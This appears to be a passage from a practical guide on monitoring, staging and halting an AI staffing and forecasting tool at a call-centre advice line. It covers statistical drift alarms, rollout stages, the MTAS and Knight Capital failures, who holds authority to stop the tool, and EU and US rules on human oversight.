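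If the alarm is set at a total of 240, this version detects a lasting 11% under-forecast after about five days. It gives a false alarm roughly once in 450 days if the tool always forecasts 5% low, and far less often if the forecasts are right on average. The original rule of 10% over 14 days would take about 13 days to detect the same failure, because its window would still include good days from before the failure. Both delays are in addition to the 14 days before staff work the first affected schedule.

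These averages assume that each day's error is independent of the previous day's. Real errors tend to persist, because a flu outbreak or a confusing letter to customers can raise calls for a week. There will then be more false alarms than the table shows. The planners can estimate how many more by running the trigger on a year of old forecasts and counting the alarms. They can then add 11% to the calls from a random date onwards and see how long the trigger takes to raise an alarm. This test needs no statistical theory and uses the advice line's own calls.

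### Many metrics and repeated looks

A deployer that tracks bias by weekday, refused preferences, late changes and the other recommended measures can soon have 20 charts. If each chart gives a false alarm once every 370 days on average, and the charts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − (369/370)^20, or 5.3%. The planners would face a false alarm about every 19 days, and after a few months they might stop looking at the alarms.

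Setting the lines at 3.8 standard deviations on each of the 20 charts would restore the old rate of one false alarm in about 370 days for all the charts together, but each chart would then take over 400 days to detect a shift of one standard deviation. It is better to attach stop conditions to two or three metrics that indicate serious harm and let the others produce alerts that an analyst reviews once a week. Related metrics, such as waiting times and forecast error, tend to cross their lines together, so their false alarms fall on fewer days than this calculation implies.

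Checking one comparison repeatedly causes a similar problem. Suppose the advice line compares the tool with the spreadsheet over ten weeks, using a statistical test that finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none. That rate applies only if the managers look once, at the end. If they look every two weeks and act on the first significant result, the error rate rises to about 14%. Five separate experiments would give 23%, but here each look includes the data from the previous ones. After 20 looks the rate is about 25%, and if the managers never stop looking, they are certain to get a false result eventually.

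Group-sequential tests, which clinical trials use, limit false positives from repeated checks by planning the checks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each than a single test would. Pocock's method and the O'Brien–Fleming method both keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. With five checks, Pocock's method counts a result only if chance would produce it less than 1.6% of the time, at every check. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold starts at about one in 200,000 and rises to 4.1% at the last check. Pocock's method can stop earlier, so it suits a comparison where delay would harm callers. With O'Brien–Fleming, the managers are unlikely to abandon a tool over one bad fortnight, and the final threshold is close to the 5% a single test would use.

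Both methods depend on the managers sticking to the timetable. If the director asks for an extra look after a bad week, the calculation no longer holds. Always-valid tests allow people to look whenever they like, and are easiest to understand as a bet.

The planners can set the threshold using an imaginary bet. They start with £1 and every day stake half of what they have on calls exceeding the forecast. If they win, the pot grows by half, and if they lose, it shrinks by half. When the forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, the bet is fair, and the chance that the pot will ever reach £20 is at most 1 in 20. The planners can therefore check the pot every day for years and stop the tool if the pot reaches £20, with at most a 5% risk of ever stopping it without cause.

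If calls shift upwards by one standard deviation, they exceed the forecast on 84% of days, and a new pot reaches £20 after about 13 days. If the tool first works well for 30 days, the pot typically shrinks to about a penny, and it then takes about 32 days to reach £20 once calls shift. A guarantee against ever raising a false alarm makes the test slow to detect a failure that begins late.

### When no breach has happened

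Statistics are just as necessary when the count is zero. One of the advice line's teams works about 300 shifts a fortnight. If a fortnight's pilot with that team produces no breach of the rest rules, the planners know that those 300 shifts were legal, but they can be less sure that the next 300 will be.

If each shift had a probability p of breaching a rule, the chance of seeing no breaches in 300 shifts would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So 300 clean shifts rule out only breach rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The rule of three generalizes this to n trials without an event, where the highest plausible rate is about 3/n.

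The whole line works 3,000 shifts a fortnight, so a 1% rate would mean 30 breaches. Even if all ten teams went a fortnight without a breach, the true rate could still be 0.1%, or three breaches a fortnight. To rule out a rate above one breach in 10,000 shifts, the line would need 30,000 shifts without a breach, or 20 weeks of schedules.

The rule of three also assumes that breaches occur at random, which those caused by coding mistakes usually don't. A scheduling tool might handle every ordinary week correctly but miscount the hours of rest on the night the clocks change, and testing more ordinary weeks wouldn't reveal the mistake. The planners will learn more from a dozen test cases chosen to be awkward, such as a clock change, a public holiday or someone who works for two teams. After launch, a simple program can check every schedule for breaches before it goes out, so this limit doesn't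 have to rely on a sample.

### Newer methods for monitoring models

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for monitoring deployed models that tries to combine the betting approach with the adaptability a changing service needs. The method first compares each new prediction error with a stored set of earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. The method bets against this, and the pot grows if large errors keep coming.

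An older version of this approach sounds an alarm at any change in the data, including a shift in the mix of callers that leaves the forecasts as accurate as before. WATCH runs a second monitor on the model's inputs alone. When that monitor detects a change, WATCH gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. It sounds the alarm only if the errors still look unusual after this adjustment.

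The combination of alarms also suggests a cause. If both monitors go off, the inputs have probably moved too far from the model's training data. If only the main one goes off, the relationship between inputs and results has probably changed. At the advice line, for example, the same customer mailing might now bring in twice as many calls.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on existing datasets rather than in live use. In medical spending data with a harmless change in the mix of patients, the older version raised needless alarms and WATCH didn't. The results for harmful changes were mixed. The next table gives the average number of observations before an alarm, with the risk of ever raising a false alarm held at 1%.

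| Data | WATCH | Older betting method | Tracking the model's failures directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH was over three times as fast as the direct method but no faster than the older betting method, so its advantage over the betting method is that it avoids needless alarms.

Prinster and colleagues also tested a variant that deals with the shrinking pot. It starts a new bet at every observation and adds the pots together, so a long good spell does little to delay the alarm. Its guarantee is weaker, promising only that false alarms come at least a chosen number of observations apart on average (20,000 in these tests). Detection took 102 observations for medical spending, compared with 111 for a rival method, and 143 for superconductors, compared with 193. The variant had no advantage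 on the bicycle hire data, where it took 156 observations and the rival took 154.

The guarantees rest on assumptions that staffing data may not meet. The basic betting method assumes that the order of the observations carries no information. WATCH relaxes this assumption to allow certain changes, but earlier versions of the paper left out a necessary condition: new data may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. The researchers have since corrected the theorem and say the experiments are unaffected. In a call centre, a busy morning often leads to a busy afternoon, and Mondays differ from Tuesdays. Monitoring forecast errors removes some of these patterns, but rarely all of them.

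WATCH could also take too long to raise an alarm. If the advice line gave it one total a day and it needed as many observations as in these tests, an alarm would take four to six months. Half-hourly figures would cut this to one to two weeks, but the order of the figures matters most between neighbouring half-hours. Until someone tests WATCH on call or staffing data, a CUSUM that a planner can keep in a spreadsheet is probably the better choice for an employer of this size.

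## Stages of launch and degrees of stopping

The advice line can give a tool power in stages, rather than running it for all 300 staff at once, and check the results before each increase. A stop then takes the tool back one or more stages, to an arrangement that staff already know.

For the scheduling tool, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Needed before the next stage |
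|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Rest-rule breaches and uncovered hours in the drafts | How staff would react to the shifts | No breaches, even in awkward test weeks, and no more uncovered hours than in the planners' schedules |
| Advisory mode, one team | What the manager changes and why | Any effect on waiting times | An explanation for the most common changes |
| Advisory mode, three teams | Whether the results depended on one manager | What happens when every team wants the same flexible staff | Results at least as good as the planners' in a fair comparison |
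| Advisory mode, all ten teams | Waiting times, and differences between groups of staff | How the tool would do without managers' corrections | Unedited drafts that score as well as the edited ones |
| Enforced mode | How the tool handles cases that managers would have changed | How managers would have handled them | No later stage; the stop conditions stay in force |

The step into enforced mode is the largest. In advisory mode, the results depend on both the tool's drafts and the managers' changes. If managers change 5% of the shifts and thereby prevent most of the long Monday waits, waiting times will look fine until those changes stop in enforced mode. The planners therefore need to score the drafts as they were before anyone edited them.

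When workers get 14 days' notice of their shifts, it takes four weeks to collect two weeks of worked shifts. The four stages before enforced mode therefore need at least 16 weeks. A provider that promises full operation within a month would have to skip most of them.

A tool can also skip stages without anyone intending it. If the provider replaces the forecasting model overnight, the new version runs in enforced mode without ever having run in shadow mode. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35*, which requires Australian agencies to roll out AI in phases, also expects them to understand what automatic updates do in live use and whether the updates can be disabled. The advice line should have the option to disable updates written into its contract, and run each major update in shadow mode before enforcing it.

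### Fair comparisons

Before expanding the tool from three teams to ten, the managers need to know whether it did better than the planners would have. Comparing waiting times for the three teams with those for the other seven would not show this, because all ten answer the same queue. If the tool rosters its three teams well, callers wait less whichever team picks up.

Shared staff cause a worse problem. Suppose five teams use the tool and five don't, and the tool fills 30 uncovered hours by booking flexible staff whom the other teams would have used. The teams using the tool now have 30 fewer uncovered hours and the others have 30 more. The comparison shows a gap of 60 hours in the tool's favour, but the line as a whole has no fewer uncovered hours.

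Comparing the weeks before and after launch avoids this, but a public holiday or a mailing may explain the difference. A better method is a switchback experiment, which runs the whole line with the tool in some weeks and with the old process in others, in random order. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) cites a 1941 study that alternated the diets of dairy cows to see how much milk they gave. Online platforms use the method because their customers affect one another, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes how platforms treat an entire city as one unit.

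The main difficulty is that effects carry over from one period to the next. Advisers who have worked a badly planned week may be off sick at the start of the next. If the tool assigns someone a late Sunday shift, that also limits whom the planners can roster on Monday morning. Under the model in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, halving the error of a simple comparison takes at least eight times as many periods. If the analyst discards the observations just after each switch, halving the error takes only a little over four times as many.

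Longer blocks lose fewer days to this rule but provide fewer comparisons, a trade-off that *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats as central to the design. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that a switchback can produce many observations from relatively few independent assignments. If the advice line alternates in two-week blocks for 12 weeks, it collects 1,680 half-hours of data but from only six blocks. There are 20 ways to give three of them to the tool, so even if the tool had the best three blocks, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. One-week blocks allow 924 ways, but discarding the first two days of each block leaves five days of data in seven.

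Regular cycles and other changes made at the same time can also affect the comparison, according to *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024). If the line sends out letters every second week and turns the tool on and off in alternate weeks, the tool might be on for all of the letter weeks or none of them. A random order makes this unlikely. For forecast accuracy, the side-by-side comparison with the spreadsheet is enough.

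### Automatic tests of new software

Internet companies can compare two versions of their software in minutes. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix did this. In a canary test, a small random group of users gets the new version while a control group gets the old one. Netflix's earlier system used statistical tests that were valid only if the results were checked once, but developers checked them repeatedly. Lindon and colleagues replaced those tests with a sequential test that, like the bet described earlier, stays valid however often the results are checked.

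Their test compares whole distributions of delays, because the average can stay the same while more viewers face very long delays. In one release, titles started slightly more slowly, and the test detected this in about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier approach would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

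Lindon and colleagues credit the idea behind Netflix's gates to earlier sequential tests and an earlier system for automated rollouts, which compared only averages. Their gates alerted developers. A follow-up, *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), describes the full response, in which the company halts the release and restores the previous version. Automatic rollback is now common enough to appear in government guidance. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends health checks before a new version receives any traffic, and suggests monitoring throughout deployment so that a failure triggers a rollback.

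The advice line gets enough calls for a test like Netflix's, but it can't assign callers at random to two rosters when they all wait in one queue. With a 1% risk of a false alarm, the formula that Lindon and colleagues use would typically need about 1,200 calls in each group to detect a fall from 80% to 63% in the share answered within 20 seconds. That is little more than a day's traffic, but calls in the same queue aren't independent evidence, since one bad hour delays hundreds of them together. The method would work better for the app in which staff request shifts, where the line could give a new version to 30 people and watch for failed requests.

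### What each action can fix

A deployer has several ways to reduce a tool's powers, and each works for some failures only.

| Action | Works when | Doesn't help when |
|---|---|---|
| Block one output | A single shift is unlawful or impossible, and a check finds it before publication | The same cause will keep producing bad shifts |
| Drop to advisory mode | Managers can recognise the errors | The error is invisible from one team, or managers approve everything |
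| Roll back | An update or a changed setting caused the fault | Demand has changed, or the incoming data are wrong |
| Freeze the last sound schedule and repeat its pattern | The latest run went wrong and planners need a few days | Leave, staffing or demand has changed since |
| Hand over to people | The tool is at fault, even if nobody knows why | People rely on the same bad data, or there are too few staff |

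Suppose a change in benefit rules adds 300 calls a day. The previous version of the forecasting tool was trained on the same past data as the current one, so a rollback would replace one low forecast with another. Planners who have read about the new rules can raise the forecast themselves. Advisory mode would help less, because a manager who sees only her own team's draft schedule cannot tell that the whole phone line is understaffed.

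Rollback can also cause data loss. If staff have entered 200 leave requests since the update, the old version may not be able to read them. The Digital Transformation Agency wants rollback strategies to protect data as well as restore the software.

When nobody knows the cause, handing over to people is usually safest because it doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis. But it takes time to organise, so the planners might freeze the schedule for two or three days while they prepare.

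### Shifts already published

None of these actions changes the 14 days of shifts already published. For example, if a fault makes the forecasts too low, the trigger fires after 10 days of bad results, and the planning manager halts the tool that morning, the published shifts will still be based on the low forecasts.

exposure = days of bad results before the halt + days already published = 10 + 14 = 24 days

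If 110 calls arrive per half-hour instead of 100, about 9,000 more callers than usual wait over 20 seconds during those 24 days, and more than half of them call after the halt. A trigger twice as fast would shorten that period by only five days. Publishing schedules seven days ahead instead of 14 would shorten it by a week, but staff would get a week's less notice all year, even if the failure never happens.

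The alternative is to repair the published shifts. With calls 10% above forecast, the line needs two more people on the phones. Allowing for breaks and absence, that means 25 extra rostered hours per ten-hour day, or 350 over the 14 days.

Laws in some places make such repairs expensive. Oregon requires large employers in retail, hospitality and food service to give 14 days' notice of schedules. An employer that adds a shift after that deadline owes an extra hour's pay, and one that cancels a shift owes half the pay for the lost hours. Staff may refuse added shifts. Seattle has similar rules. An EU directive requires compensation for some workers with unpredictable hours when an employer cancels agreed work too late. Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for payments when employers cancel, move or cut short a shift at short notice.

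The rates in Oregon's law give an idea of the cost, although the law doesn't cover an advice line. Adding 350 hours as 70 five-hour shifts would require 70 hours of extra pay, or 20% of the wages for those shifts. If the forecast had instead been 350 hours too high, cancelling those hours would mean paying for 175 hours that nobody worked. It might be better to keep those shifts and use them for training.

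These payments move part of the cost of a bad forecast from staff to the employer, which chose the tool. The advice line should budget for them before launch, or the planning manager will be tempted to leave the bad shifts in place after halting the tool.

### A matching system abandoned halfway

In 2007, junior doctors in Britain applied for specialist training posts through an online system called the Medical Training Application Service (MTAS). It was not AI, and people marked the application forms. The government intended the system to match candidates to posts, but withdrew that function while recruitment was under way.

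*Aspiring to Excellence* (Tooke, 2008), the report of an independent inquiry, found that the selection process was rushed and technically deficient, and that doctors' calls for delay and more piloting had had little effect. There were many more applicants than places. In 2025, NHS England's *Appendix I* concluded that early warnings and feedback from pilots had been largely ignored in the wider training reform.

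Two security breaches followed in late April, which the health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, reported to Parliament (Hansard, *Medical Training Application Service*, 2007). The contractor fixed the weaknesses, outside specialists confirmed the repair, and the site reopened to the deaneries, the regional bodies that ran medical training. But on 15 May Hewitt announced that MTAS would no longer match applicants to posts (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2007). The repair had not resolved older doubts about selection, and she cited junior doctors' continuing concerns. The deaneries would make the offers themselves, and MTAS would be used only for national monitoring.

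The government also had to deal with the many applicants who had already missed out on an interview because of a disputed form. A review group guaranteed every eligible applicant an interview for their first preference, which meant 15,500 extra interviews. Posts were due to start on 1 August, 11 weeks after the announcement. Personnel Today's *Government forced to sideline shambolic Medical Training Applications Service recruitment system* reported that doctors would send CVs to individual deaneries for later applications.

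Most specialist training posts were filled, which Tooke credited to exceptional efforts by consultants, deaneries and hospital staff. The handover could not create more posts for those who missed out. Digital Health's *MTAS 'rushed and poorly communicated'* reports that the health department later replaced the national system with local recruitment for most specialties, but that Tooke still thought a national electronic application process was a good idea.

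Any deployer whose matching tool works in yearly or seasonal rounds should work out, before each round, the last date on which people could take over and still finish in time. If matching by hand takes six weeks and posts start on 1 August, that date is 20 June. The deployer should also decide which completed steps would still count after a halt, because candidates will ask immediately.

### Automatic stops and human decisions

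The government took weeks to decide about MTAS, but the American broker Knight Capital had only minutes to respond when its trading software malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The malfunction ultimately cost the firm more than $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the events. Knight had installed new code in stages on its eight servers, but a technician missed one. The stages gave little warning because orders that used the new code did not begin until 1 August. When they arrived, the missed server ran defective old code instead. In 45 minutes the system turned 212 customer orders into millions, about 4 million of which resulted in trades.

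Knight had warnings it could have used. An internal system sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff also saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the software sending the orders, although Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies elsewhere.

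Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting the system, so technicians searched for the cause while it kept trading. In one attempted repair, they misdiagnosed the fault and rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the defective code too. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the findings, the SEC announced.

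The loss was about $10 million per minute of trading. No committee could have met quickly enough to stop it, and an automatic halt at a preset limit would have been worth having even if it also caused many false alarms.

EU rules for trading firms combine automatic and human stops. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must set limits on an algorithm's orders and positions before deploying it. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. Alerts must appear within five seconds. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset, though this need not be done with a single button.

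A draft schedule resembles an unexecuted order because the advice line can delete it without harming anyone. A published shift is closer to a completed trade, because an adviser may already have arranged childcare around it. The European Commission deals with completed trades in a separate, less well-known part of its rule, which is more useful for staffing. That part requires plans for a firm's outstanding positions and a shutdown that doesn't disrupt the market.

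The comparison fails in two other ways. First, a trading firm can stay out of the market for a day, but callers will ring tomorrow even if there is no schedule. An automatic halt at two in the morning, when no planner is at work, could do more damage than a mediocre forecast. Second, staffing errors build up slowly, so if the planning manager takes a day to confirm a drift, she adds at most one day to the 24.

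Automatic stops therefore suit faults that software can identify with certainty before publication, such as a rest-rule breach or a draft with half the usual hours. They also suit tools that act within minutes, like Amazon's load-balancing software. For a slow drift in the forecast, the trigger could automatically hold back the next schedule while a person carries out the rest of the halt. That person would check that the data are real and choose the right action, but could not waive the limit.

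### Before the tool restarts

Ten months before its much larger loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade and added a line to a checklist. The company didn't consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons, and the SEC later criticised it for preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred.

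So the first condition for restarting is that the planners find a cause that explains the pattern of the failure. If they blame missing mailing dates, the forecast should have been wrong after mailings and normal otherwise. If it was also wrong in weeks without mailings, they haven't found the whole cause. Once they have, they should check whether the same weakness affects other outputs.

The fix also has to work on the cases that failed. Planners can rerun those weeks, giving the tool only the information it would have had at the time, along with some ordinary weeks to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. If the provider has retrained the model on the failed weeks, a good score on them proves little, because the answers were in its training data. In that case, the test also needs weeks that the model wasn't trained on.

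Testing on new weeks takes longer than the advice line's example rule implies. The rule requires 14 days of good forecasts in shadow mode, but a forecast made 14 days ahead can't be scored until that day arrives, so the test lasts 28 days. By the earlier calculation, a stop rule is worth having only if at least a quarter of its triggers are genuine, and doubling the length of a halt raises that share to 40%. A deployer can shorten the wait by relying more on reruns of past weeks, but the evidence will be weaker.

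Someone other than the person who made the repair should approve the restart. Whoever made the repair knows the most about the fault, but has also just spent weeks becoming convinced that the solution is right. The approver can ask for the failed cases, the new results and an explanation of any results that still look wrong.

The tool should then return at a lower stage than the one it left. A scheduling tool halted in enforced mode might restart in advisory mode for three teams, and return to the other seven after a fortnight of worked shifts. A tool halted purely because of a measurement error, like the double-counted calls mentioned earlier, need not drop a stage. If a repaired tool breaches the same limit again within 90 days, it should go back to shadow mode, and the advice line should reconsider whether to keep it.

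## Who has the authority to halt the tool

The advice line's stop condition names the planning manager on duty as the person who must halt the forecasting tool. This gives her the authority to halt it, but she cannot do so if only two people in the software team have accounts that can change the tool's mode and both are on holiday when the trigger fires.

A person has stop authority only if all of these are true:

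- she knows of the problem;
- her employer allows her to act on it;
- she can technically halt the tool;
- nobody will punish her for doing so.

If any one of these is missing, the tool keeps running. For example, the Amazon manager who wanted enforcement switched off had to ask a product manager to do it.

The table applies these tests to six candidates at an employer that has bought a scheduling tool but made no special arrangements for stopping it. At the advice line, the shift manager would be one of the ten team managers.

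| | Knows of the problem | Has permission | Can technically halt the tool | Safe from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift manager | At once, for her own team | Unclear | Usually only changes single shifts | Doubtful, if her bosses judge her on costs |
| Operations director | Late, from reports | Yes | Has to ask someone | Mostly, but may have promised savings |
| Software team | Sees errors and outages, not bad shifts | For outages and security | Yes | Doubtful, if a halt counts as downtime |
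| Provider | Sees faults shared by several customers | As the contract says | Yes, if it hosts the tool | Loses money and reputation |
| Worker representative | Hears from many teams | Rarely | No | Often has legal protection |
| Independent board | Only what others send it | Usually only to recommend | No | Yes |

None of the six passes every test. The shift manager is the first to see a bad schedule but can't stop the tool from producing another, and the director who could order a halt may not hear about the problem for weeks.

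Some of these gaps are easy to close. An administrator can give the planning manager the right account in a few minutes, and a paragraph in her job description can give her permission to halt the tool. Other gaps come with the role. A software engineer can see that the tool is returning errors, but not that a valid schedule has put four new advisers on the same late shift. A provider may be the only party that sees the same fault at five employers, but it also has the most to lose by reporting it.

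The hardest decision is whether worker representatives should have the authority to halt a tool. They can gather evidence that no single manager has. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a survey by National Nurses United in which significant portions of its members disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and handover notes. But the union also campaigns for legal minimum staffing ratios, and an employer may fear that the union would use a right to halt tools as leverage in bargaining.

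Without such a right, representatives depend on persuasion. CalMatters' *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* reports that in 2024 Kaiser Permanente tested an AI tool that rated the empathy and tone of voice of nurses on its advice lines. Nurses signed a petition for more transparency and a say in the matter. The tests ended that November, though not necessarily because of the petition, and union representatives heard that managers might bring the tool back.

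As a middle option, the advice line could let a representative demand a written decision from the planning manager within one working day and appeal a refusal to a director who had no part in choosing the tool.

### Whether people feel safe stopping it

A policy can give staff permission to halt a tool, but they judge the risk of punishment by what happened to the last person who did. Only 38% of the 202 nurses in the August 2026 Black Book poll felt safe overriding AI, TechTarget reports. A third said they had become less willing to report a near miss, meaning a mistake that could have hurt a patient but didn't. About half said their employers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching.

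The survey is weak evidence about scheduling tools. It was a commercial poll, and TechTarget does not report how Black Book chose the nurses or worded the question. Even with a random sample, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 31% to 45%. Some of the other 62% may have been unsure rather than afraid. The nurses were also describing AI in general, including tools for patient records and risk alerts, and only 59% of them used staffing algorithms. Still, overriding one recommendation is a smaller step than halting a tool for a whole ward, so nurses who are afraid to override would presumably hesitate to halt.

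Even mild punishment can change how staff behave. Seven current and former Kaiser advice nurses told CalMatters that managers routinely criticised people who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, or summoned them to performance meetings. One nurse, a union steward, had attended meetings where managers agreed that a colleague's only fault was not finishing in time. She had never seen anyone lose their job for taking too long. Kaiser denies using average call length to assess staff. If the nurses are right, though, someone who has been through one of those meetings will probably keep the next call short.

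Other industries have given workers the right to stop dangerous work, but workers often don't use it. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber et al., 2018) examines the reasons, one of which is that the work doesn't get done. The planning manager would face the same problem, because if she halts the tool, her own planners have to build the next schedule by hand, and the overtime may come out of her budget.

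The advice line can remove that penalty by charging the overtime to the tool's budget. It can also publish a short account of each halt, including those that proved unnecessary, so that staff can see that nothing bad happened to the person who halted the tool. If ten team managers go a year without pausing the tool, the head of operations should ask them why.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives deployers some of what they need, though the relevant rules don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. In employment, the list includes AI that makes decisions about the terms of a job, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or evaluates their performance. This clearly covers a matching tool that sends difficult calls to the advisers with the best past scores, but not a forecasting tool that predicts only the number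 of calls. A scheduling tool that uses only contracts and availability is harder to classify, and its deployer should take legal advice.

In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* mostly concerns the technical ability to stop a high-risk system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

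The Act doesn't describe a safe state for a staff schedule. A sensible reading is that when the tool is halted, published shifts stay visible and planners can still edit them, so a stop button that also locked staff out of next week's schedule would be a poor way to comply.

*Article 26*, as adopted in 2024, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. The deployer must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work.

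If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A tool that discriminates against older advisers, or that repeatedly rosters people without enough rest, could meet that test. A forecast that makes callers wait 70 seconds generally wouldn't, so the advice line still needs its own limits for ordinary failures.

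The duty to suspend falls on the employer as an organisation. Neither article specifies which employee may halt the tool, or protects that employee from dismissal. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 lets member states adopt laws, and encourage collective agreements, that are more favourable to workers. A union could therefore negotiate protection from dismissal for the employee who halts the tool.

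The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The rules will now apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Few employers know when their provider will next redesign its software, so it makes sense to ask now for the contract to include the stop function.

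The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, doubts that formal human oversight is enough. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) questions several common assumptions, including that operators have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override the system. In May 2026 the EDPS followed with a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper, its questions cover whether operators have the authority to override, suspend or disregard outputs, and whether the organisation has escalation procedures, logs and an analysis of causes after failures. Private employers can use the same questions before the rules that bind them start to apply.

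### Protection for platform overseers

The EU has gone further for delivery riders, drivers and others who get their work through apps. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, a platform must have enough people with the competence, training and authority to oversee its automated systems and override their decisions. The directive protects those people from dismissal, discipline "and other adverse treatment" for doing this work. It is the only one of these laws that directly covers all four tests.

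The directive applies to systems that "take or support" important decisions about people, including their working time and assignments, so a platform can't avoid it by calling its tool advisory. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate the effects of those decisions with workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent a repeat, which can include ending the system's use. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account.

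The protection covers only the people whom the platform has put in charge of oversight, so a rider who refuses an unsafe delivery has to rely on other rules. It also applies only to digital labour platforms, so it would not normally cover the advice line.

In most of the EU, platforms' overseers don't have this protection in national law yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the necessary laws. In late November, Human Rights Watch (2026, *EU*) counted three that had done so (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and eight that hadn't even published a draft. Two days after the deadline, Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*) added Lithuania to the list, citing a survey by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform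 workers' employment status. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

Germany was among the countries that missed the deadline. dpa-AFX's *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer* (2026) reports that the German labour ministry said discussions within the government were continuing and promised a draft soon. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and Human Rights Watch notes that in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a separate directive on whistleblowers. Until a country writes the directive into national law, an overseer at a private platform there generally can't enforce it against her employer, because EU directives bind governments rather than companies.

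### American rules

In the United States, the most detailed rules on halting AI apply to the federal government. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, with or without human oversight. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, this includes decisions about access to employment. It is unclear whether ordinary shift scheduling qualifies.

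Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for high-impact AI, including testing before launch, ongoing monitoring, trained operators and, where feasible, a fail-safe. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool must review the assessment of its effects, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it.

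This stop condition depends on a tool's safeguards rather than its results. An agency would have to switch off a scheduling tool that has no monitoring, even if it performs well, but could keep using a fully documented tool that produces mediocre schedules.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Managers under pressure will often believe this describes their situation, as Queensland Health's managers did when they relaxed the criterion for launching their payroll system. The memorandum makes waivers harder to hide by requiring the officer to make the decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency normally has to publish a summary too.

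Small pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt in or out where possible. A three-team trial like the advice line's might qualify, but its staff would need a realistic way to keep their old schedules.

Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace M-25-21 and the Biden administration's earlier memorandum to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. Two very different administrations kept minimum practices, which suggests the idea may last, but neither memorandum binds private employers.

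California may now protect people in private hospitals who override AI. When CalMatters reported on Kaiser in the summer of 2026, the state legislature was considering several bills on AI at work, including one to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation if they override automated care recommendations. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on automated decisions at work, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. He had until 30 September to act on the 2026 bills, so an employer would need to check whether they became law before relying on them. Even if the bill for doctors and nurses became law, it might not protect a charge nurse who rejects a roster, because it covers recommendations about care.

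### How many people should be able to stop it

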